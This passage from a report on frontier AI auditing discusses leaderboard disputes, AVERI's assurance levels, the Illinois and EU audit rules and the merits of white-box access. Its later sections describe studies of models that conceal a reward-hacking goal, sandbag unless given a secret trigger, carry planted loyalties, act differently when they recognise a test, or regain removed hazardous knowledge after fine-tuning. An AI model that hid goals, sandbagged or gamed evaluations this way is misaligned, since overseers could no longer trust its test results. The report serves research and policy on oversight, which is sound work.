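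Arena disputed much of this. It pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also said that any developer could test private variants if there was capacity. In its own analysis, Arena estimated that the benefit of private testing was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, with no human votes.

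Arena is probably right that luck alone gives a modest advantage. The paper's simulations are inconsistent, showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The error margins in the experiment with identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. By a rough estimate, the best of 27 identical models would typically beat the average by about two standard errors, or some 20 points. That advantage is enough to pass several rivals, but new votes would gradually remove it.

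But new votes would not remove the advantage of choosing the variant that Arena's voters like most from 27 that really differ. Arena regards this as helping developers find their best model. That is true only if voters' preferences are a good measure of quality, which is a question of construct validity that more votes can't settle.

Singh and several of her colleagues worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Others were at universities including Stanford, Princeton and MIT. The group asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and Arena has only partly complied. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it keeps a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers can still test several private variants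 and receive the results confidentially.

### Benchmarks that serve oversight

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, shows how much the public can learn from a well-made benchmark. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to complete, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The figure covers only the benchmark's projects, not remote work as a whole, but a labour minister could understand it without knowing anything about language models. Building the index didn't require a frontier model. It didn't require a university either, since it came mainly from a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, and a company, Scale AI.

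An Arena score can help a customer choose between two models, but a regulator can't tell from a 50-point rise alone what a model can newly do. Regulators need that information more as computing power becomes a poorer guide to ability. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models. He wants rules to take account of what models can do.

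A benchmark serves oversight if its scores help people make decisions such as whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Its makers also have to publish unfavourable results, check for leaked questions and retest some of the same models whenever they revise the tasks. Universities have a good reason to do this work because little of it helps developers advertise their models.

Costa's audit of the public record suggests where universities could start. In his sample, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme, which leaves few independent checks on it. None of the 35 open-weight models had a METR time horizon. He estimates that researchers would need to run about 23 to 31 models on both versions of a test to detect a 10% change in its scale. A university could do much of that work with open-weight models, without any developer's permission.

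## The case for specialist auditors and government testers

A university can retest open-weight models at its own pace and publish whatever it finds. But people who examine an unreleased model inside a company may have only days or weeks, and the company may not let them publish. They may also see trade secrets or details that would help someone make a weapon. The most detailed proposal for auditing frontier AI therefore gives the main role to professional auditors, supervised by governments.

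Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024, is a leading advocate of this approach. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit. Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI was founded on the idea that AI companies shouldn't judge their own work. In an interview quoted by The Decoder, Brundage said that while he was at OpenAI, companies were working out the norms for testing by themselves. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that outside checks make sense whether AI is "a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one".

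AVERI's founding framework is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with 47 co-authors. It lists assessment non-profits and companies, law firms, accounting firms, government bodies and penetration testers, who break into computer systems at the owner's request, as likely auditors. Universities aren't on the list, and research institutions appear only as possible partners. The paper doesn't argue against universities, though, and some of the co-authors work at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and MIT.

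The reasons for preferring professionals to academics are mostly practical. Academics build careers on publications, but much of an auditor's work stays secret. AVERI's "double-blind" pilot with Google, for example, ended with a confidential report to the company and no public safety score. In biosecurity, even the test questions may be too hazardous to publish. Export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information, which is a problem for departments with many international students. An audit that requires engineers to monitor a company for several years is also hard to combine with teaching and doctoral theses.

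### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, which may be laws, industry norms or the developer's own policies. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". A professor who finds a dangerous flaw in a public chatbot has done an evaluation, which may be very useful, but not an audit by this definition.

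The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as an agent deleting important files, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would look at the whole company because good results for one part can be misleading. A company's main chatbot may be well protected while a riskier model runs internally. Someone may give a model new tools after testing ends. The public API may have strong defences while the model's weights are easy to steal.

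The framework defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API tests of several model versions, with filters on and off; chain-of-thought and logits; company statements; some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
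| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access; safety cases; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process or decision | Compromised monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
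| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several separately chosen audit teams | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes company statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of API tests gave no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model being audited is the one customers use. These checks should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they won't reliably catch a company that sets out to deceive.

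AAL-3 auditors try to catch deception too, partly through compute accounting, which tracks what a company's processors have been doing. If the records account for only 80% of the processors' capacity, for example, the auditor can ask about the other 20%. AAL-4 is meant for situations where people expect determined cheating, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. The auditor would use hardware attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic proof of the code it is running, and would offer rewards to whistleblowers.

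Only AAL-1 was clearly feasible in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples of this level. The paper expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The cost estimates come with "very high uncertainty", and the levels are early sketches that nobody has tested across many audits.

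An audit at any level also goes out of date. Developers constantly change models, filters and system prompts, so under the framework auditors should state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change. Governance might need a thorough review once or twice a year, a new training run would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor the public API continuously. This schedule needs permanent staff, which is perhaps the best argument for a dedicated profession.

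### Legal duties in Illinois and the EU

Auditors also need clients, and two sets of rules are starting to provide them. In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the first US law to make large AI developers hire independent auditors. The EU's requirement is in Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026.

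| | Illinois Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| What outsiders examine | Whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure | The model's dangerous abilities and tendencies, and its safeguards |
| When | Every year from January 2028 | During each full risk assessment of a model |
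| Who picks the outsiders | The developer | The developer |
| Main exemption | Compliance with an equivalent federal rule | The model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days of the developer receiving it | A summary of the developer's own report on the model, where needed to manage risk |

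The Illinois audit is closer to a compliance check than a safety test. Developers write their own safety frameworks, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, and the auditor reports whether they followed those frameworks. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass. The audit may also miss some capable models, because the Act counts a model as frontier only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. One such model is enough to bring a large developer under the Act, but the required framework wouldn't have to cover its smaller models.

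At the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost a developer 0.2% of its annual revenue. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A fine alone would give a large developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

The EU requirement is more demanding about the model itself, but its second exemption could apply often. The European think tank interface argued that the Code should require outside assessment unless a four-week search found nobody qualified. The published Code has a similar rule and gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer whose search fails can go ahead without an external evaluation if it accounts for the extra uncertainty. Qualified evaluators may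 be hard to find, since *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. A qualified university team that answered such a call would make it harder for a developer to use the exemption.

### Could a university team qualify?

A university team should have little trouble showing enough expertise under Europe's Code, whose suggested qualifications include a relevant PhD and having designed a published, peer-reviewed evaluation method. But the Code also requires external evaluators to have suitable information security and to protect commercial secrets. People who might gain access to unreleased weights can expect background checks. A department would probably need separate computers, locked rooms and rules about which students could join.

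Universities can meet such conditions when they choose to. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins both do classified research, but they rely on large professional staffs and have little in common with an ordinary computer science department. On a more modest scale, HAL, a group at Princeton, helped found the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 alongside METR, Transluce, AVERI and others. The forum sets shared standards for evaluators, so at least one university group is already among the specialists.

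The rules on independence are harder to apply to a university. The Code requires an evaluator to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A large university doesn't depend on any one AI company, but one of its labs might get half of its funding from Google. The Code doesn't set a threshold for how much funding is too much. It applies the test to "a natural or legal person," so the result may depend on whether the university or the professor counts as the evaluator.

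Illinois disqualifies an auditor if either side has "a financial interest in the other party". A research grant probably gives a company no financial interest in the university that receives it, so the Illinois rule might allow an arrangement that the Code forbids. A university endowment with shares in Google's parent company is a more obvious problem. The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", and it isn't clear whether shares held through an index fund would count.

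The Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to assess internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, since financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. A computer science department would also lack experience with formal audits.

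A university team could therefore probably qualify in Europe as an evaluator of a risk it knows well, such as misuse of virology. It could also lead an AAL-1 audit, which the framework allows a small team to do under lighter independence rules. Leading an Illinois audit would be much harder without an accounting or law firm as a partner. *Frontier AI Auditing* allows such partnerships, in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit and hires specialists for parts of it.

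### Who pays, and who chooses?

Professional auditors may have the time and the security, but someone has to pay them. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, it accepts API credits (which pay for use of a company's models) from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. By contrast, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges frontier developers to avoid subsidising private companies.

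Both policies are reasonable. An auditor that takes no company money relies on donors, and there may be too few to pay for annual audits of every large developer. API credits are worth money, and a company can stop giving them. But testers can't test a model without using it, and the EU Code tells developers to give evaluators enough computing power. Credits for a particular evaluation seem fairly harmless, but they would be more like a gift if an organisation came to rely on them for its other work.

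Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when auditors need their clients' business. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed or tolerated enormous frauds, as failures of a system in which auditors earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial auditors now commonly treat a client as a possible threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their firm's fees. Even if all its clients paid equal fees, an AI auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. There are barely that many frontier developers, and they won't all hire the same auditor. Universities would depend less on any one client, because even a large audit contract would be a tiny part of their income.

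Brundage has suggested one remedy, a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Developers might pay into a common fund, for instance, and a regulator would assign the auditors. An auditor would then have no reason to please a company in the hope of being hired again. But Illinois and the EU both let developers choose their auditors. Illinois also lets developers pay them, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the result. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill even though it lacked Brundage's rule.

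*Frontier AI Auditing* considers other arrangements, including payment by insurers, who would lose money if an audit missed a serious risk. It doesn't recommend any of them yet, because there is little evidence about which works best. But it calls for progress by the end of 2026, before the industry gets used to companies paying auditors of their choice.

### Company money and jobs on campus

Academics also have financial ties to AI companies, which fund university research and hire most new AI PhDs. A doctoral student who wants a job at OpenAI has an obvious reason not to embarrass the company.

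*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI adopt a standard safeguard from professional auditing, a cooling-off period during which auditors can't join a company they have audited. This would be inconvenient for specialists, but it could seriously deter doctoral students, because an audit in the final year of a PhD might rule out some of the best-paid jobs in the field just as they start looking for work. The paper suggests that recent company employees could work on narrow technical tasks instead of leading an audit, and a similar arrangement might suit students.

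Free products create a weaker tie, but to many more people. In July 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which gives selected academics free access to its models, starting with 10,000 that summer (Campbell, *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, 2026). This could greatly help researchers whose universities can't afford a subscription, but it could also leave some researchers dependent on a company whose models they might one day examine. Researchers should at least disclose their free access when they publish findings about OpenAI.

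Academics' ties to AI companies don't show that they treat those companies leniently, and specialists have many of the same ties. Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and *Frontier AI Auditing* says that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Tenured professors have an advantage over both specialists and students because their salaries don't depend on another contract or a company job.

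### Government testers

Government institutes avoid most of these problems because taxpayers fund them. They can also work with classified information, which matters most for nuclear and biological risks. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the UK and US institutes found safety problems in some models before release, and the developers fixed them. But the framework would give most auditing to private organisations, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and because relying on one institution could give it too much power over AI.

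Another weakness is that governments can get in one another's way, as events in September 2026 showed. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

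Two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the account when Kelly's article appeared.

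The UK institute has kept some access. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute tested them with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. American testers may still have seen the models first. The institute can also test a model after its release, but that is too late to influence the decision to release it.

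The US government's reviews are hardly transparent. The Trump administration has declined to publish its security framework for AI, and Semafor reported that prominent organisations on the left and right had jointly asked for its release. Outsiders can't judge how strict a test is if the government won't say what it requires. Government testers don't take money from companies, but they answer to politicians, who may care about trade, secrecy or national advantage as much as safety. Universities in several countries would be harder for any one government to control, though academics who want early access to an American model would face the same gatekeepers.

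### Speed and staff

Specialists can work quickly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers agreed the scope of their investigation with OpenAI on 29 July and published their report four weeks later, on 26 August, according to MINT Research. Peer review at academic journals often takes longer than that, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. But academics can publish first and seek review later, as AI researchers usually do. The bigger obstacle may be getting several experienced people to set aside their other work for a month.

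The number of staff available probably matters more than the type of institution. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Apollo Research has roughly 15 to 20 people and METR between 21 and 50, so either is closer in size to a large university laboratory than to a government agency. But almost everyone at these two organisations works on frontier AI all year. A university could hire research engineers on the same terms, though the new unit would then be a specialist auditor in most respects, with the university providing its name and legal protection.

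Even the largest testers have to work to the developers' timetable. The UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra engineers could have run more tests in parallel, but some problems take longer than a week to investigate however many people work on them.

### Academics who develop methods, auditors who use them

The standards that Illinois wants auditors to follow barely exist for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* says there are no universally accepted criteria with enough detail, and somebody will have to develop and test them before 2028. This suggests a division of labour in which academics develop and validate the methods, and professional auditors apply them and handle the security requirements and deadlines.

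The framework comes close to proposing this. It calls academia's talent pool "impossible to ignore" and recommends research funding to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 practical, along with extra training so that professors, postdocs and graduate students can take part in audits. Accreditation would show which tasks each person was ready for. The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to run such a scheme for evaluators.

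Academics could start by testing whether auditors agree with one another. A university team could plant known faults in an open-weight model, write company records to go with it, and give the same material to several audit teams. The results would show how often the teams reached the same conclusion and how often that conclusion was correct. This would cost far less than auditing a real company several times, and regulators could use the results to decide how much to trust an AAL-2 certificate.

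One weakness of this arrangement is that academics might validate the published methods while auditors relied on unpublished ones, because auditors have to keep some tests secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. Academics might also never learn that a method had failed in a real audit, since the full report would be confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. Its inspectors could examine complete audits and would be well placed to tell researchers which methods had failed.

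## Does access to a model's internals reveal what outside testing misses?

An AAL-3 auditor would have white-box access to all of a company's models. Developers have strong incentives to refuse such access, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so auditors need to show that it reveals faults other tests miss. The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning, which has brought out abilities that prompting did not. Tools that read activations have a less consistent record.

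### How the main methods work

In a gradient-guided search, a tester looks for inputs that make a model fail. The tester calculates gradients for the input instead of the weights to estimate how each change to the input would affect the chance of a harmful answer, then tries the most promising changes first. This works well for images, where the tester can adjust each pixel slightly. It is harder for text because there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so the gradient only suggests which tokens to swap. The search often produces gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. Testers can also alter the activations directly, although the resulting failures may not correspond to any prompt a user could write.

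Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that safety training only taught the model not to use, but it may also teach the model something new, as in the virology example. A careful tester therefore fine-tunes a similar model that never had the ability on the same examples. If that model improves much less, the first one probably already had the ability before fine-tuning.

A linear probe scores activations for one property, such as dishonesty, after training on labelled examples of honest and dishonest text. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activation is (2, −1), the probe's weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and its bias, a constant added at the end, is −1. The score is

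(1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 1 = 1.5.

The logistic function turns any score into a number between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82.

The 82% figure is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the model is lying only if the text resembles the training examples and contains lies about as often. Suppose a probe flags 80% of lies and 10% of honest answers, and a model lies in 10 of 1,000 answers. The probe will flag eight lies and 99 honest answers, so only about 7% of the answers it flags will be lies. The probe may also have learned to detect something that accompanied dishonesty in the training examples, such as negative wording. Even a probe that detects false statements perfectly can't show that the model is deceiving anyone, since a model has to process false statements to correct them.

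A probe finds only what researchers have thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that helps them explore activations without choosing a property first. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few patterns, or features, from a very long list:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises using many features at once, so most of the strengths are zero. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and label it, for example as "AI regulation", often with a language model's help. The labels can be wrong and the sum is never exact, so finding no suspicious feature is weak evidence that a model is safe.

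Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + α × v.

Researchers can find a direction for honesty by subtracting a model's activations on dishonest examples from those on honest ones. They can then add a multiple of this direction to the activations as the model runs. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction has some effect on it, which a probe score can't establish. But a large change in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers should check that adding random directions of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

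### How much access does an audit need?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can't support a rigorous audit on their own. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and they often miss backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its explanations often don't match the process that produced its answer.

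Their main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only look through a model's answers for signs that it panders to users' politics. White-box access also lets the auditor test whether a probe can detect a user's stated politics in the model's activations. If it can't, that is better evidence that the model won't adjust its answers. The logic is sound, but the test would rarely clear a model, because a capable model that has just read about a user's politics will almost certainly have some trace of this in its activations, whether or not it panders. A probe could also miss the trace because it was too simple.

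Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should get at least black-box access, because it gives direct evidence about the system people use. They point out that the same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so inspecting any of these may expose bad practice but can't show how the finished model behaves. Black-box access also reveals few trade secrets and lets auditors try situations that haven't arisen yet and use one standard test on systems with very different designs. They accept that it can't reveal a developer's intentions, and that some audits will need more access.

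These positions are largely compatible. An auditor with the weights can also run the model, so white-box access provides direct evidence too, as long as the developer hands over the version that customers use. Cen and Alur's argument about direct evidence therefore counts against relying on documents but not against looking inside the model. They object to broader access mainly because it is expensive and could expose secrets.

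The more serious disagreement is about whether tests show how a model normally behaves. Cen and Alur contrast AI with human recruiters, who can hide their prejudices from an auditor. They write that results for an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is reasonable for software that scores a CV the same way every time, but it isn't safe to assume for a model that can recognise a test.

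Better black-box testing can reveal some hidden abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can prove that a model has an ability, but failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. White-box access doesn't remove this limit. Fine-tuning, for instance, needs examples of the right answer, and nobody has those for an ability that humans lack.

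### What fine-tuning uncovers

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much testers miss if they can change only a model's inputs. They used eight published methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. They saved a copy at eight points in each method's training and added one model released by another group, for a total of 65 models. They tried to recover the knowledge with five methods that change only the input and six that change the activations or weights.

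The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and for the best model from four of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
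| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Most of the knowledge was easy to recover after representation rerouting, though a tester with only black-box access would probably have concluded that the method worked. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. The method that best resisted recovery had badly damaged the model, whose output was often not fluent.

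This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. The developer of a closed model might call the test unrealistic, because customers usually can't change the model's weights. Che and colleagues reply that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied an attack that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The estimate is useful, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because the Institute's attack did better on the other five. All the models were also derived from one small model, and others may behave differently.

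### Blind audits of planted secrets

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a secret and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known example in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend, and they had trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The game showed that auditors can uncover a goal that a model has been trained to conceal. But four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and once the teams knew the answer, they couldn't repeat the audit with different tools.

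In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a harder game. They gave auditors five models. Two sandbagged by imitating a weaker model on some or all of the tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. They classified one of the five models correctly. They wrote that only one model, Cedar, was fit for release, but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests.

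The probes had pointed to Cedar, with raised dishonesty scores across many tests. But the auditors didn't trust the probes, because they also reacted to double negatives, which the other side had deliberately trained one harmless model and one sandbagging model to use. The auditors could see this happening but had no clean way to correct for it. A figure like 0.82 can hide errors like this, where grammar raises the dishonesty score.

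In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct worked example restored its full performance, and they confidently identified it as sandbagging. They still classified only two models correctly overall, partly because they ran out of time. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised the other sandbagging model's score by 35 points on the one test where it was underperforming. But a harmless model also gained 10 points on one test, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

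A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon may not need that proof, because the score after fine-tuning is more useful than an explanation of the earlier score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning to remove possible sandbagging before a test. They warn that sandbagging may have been easier to remove from their models than from a model that developed it on its own.

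### Comparing tools on many models

Sheshadri and colleagues made auditing games repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a bias against AI regulation. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It had 10 guesses per audit and succeeded if any of them was right.

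With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second language model to write a wide range of prompts. One had the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format (58.0%), another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third had it finish an answer that the auditor had started (51.6%). For these tools, the tester has to control the exact format of the text that reaches the model, which a chat window doesn't allow and a developer's API may not allow either.

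White-box tools helped only with some models. On the group that was easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3% overall, because the steered models often produced false confessions and the agent wasted time investigating them.

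Some results differed greatly from the averages. For one group of models, sparse autoencoders raised the number of audits in which the agent found the bias against AI regulation from one to eight out of 16, though two black-box tools raised it to 15. No white-box tool helped the agent discover that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent also made poor use of good evidence. When a sparse autoencoder found features about programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better auditor might get more from the same tools.

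A white-box tool can also appear useful in such comparisons just because the tester didn't ask the right questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark at Carnegie Mellon to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that each depended on one to four of 10 listed properties. Some models gave honest reasons, some gave none, and some gave confident but false ones. An AI agent saw 10 decisions, sometimes with extra information, and then had to predict others.

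| What the agent saw | Honest reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and the best gradient method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and sparse-autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Circuit tracing tries to map the steps that lead from an input to an output. Neither it nor sparse autoencoders gave a clear benefit, given a margin of error of about two points on each figure. The best gradient method gave a clear benefit, even when the model's stated reasons were false. Zhong and colleagues found that this method's scores depended mostly on whether a property affected the decision, while the other tools mainly picked up which properties were present. An auditor who wants to know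 why a model rejected someone needs to know which properties affected the decision.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two variables were named "max" and "min", but in one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The team asked AI agents to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, with and without three tools that read activations. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, but none helped here, whether the agent used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

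The tools often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Output from one tool, which translates activations into plain English, linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The test covered only tools that read activations, so it isn't evidence against steering or fine-tuning.

Other work gives further reasons for caution. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which tries to predict when an agent will use a tool, reports that plain probes were more accurate than probes built on sparse autoencoders on every measure. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested medical models with planted prejudices. Three white-box methods helped to find a racial bias, but steering made an age bias harder to find.

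White-box evidence can also make an audit look more thorough than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), reports with white-box evidence cited about 10 items each, while reports with black-box evidence cited about four. The white-box reports still cited nearly 10 when the researchers shuffled the information about which items were relevant, so a regulator who judged the reports by their citation counts would have noticed almost nothing wrong.

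### Models that behave differently when tested

The best argument for deeper access is that some models can tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave well in tests and badly in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that testers need internal access to detect and correct for this problem.

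A model sometimes writes in its chain-of-thought that it may be in a test. To find out whether such remarks affect behavior, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions, meaning rule-breaking that the model hid, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks into other reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is strong evidence that the remarks affect behavior, because the researchers changed the reasoning and measured the effect. The experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which is far less than full white-box access.

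The case for reading activations depends on whether models recognise tests without saying so in writing. Anthropic looked for such unwritten awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, using probes and a tool that puts activations into words. It found signs of it at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. When Anthropic used steering to suppress directions linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

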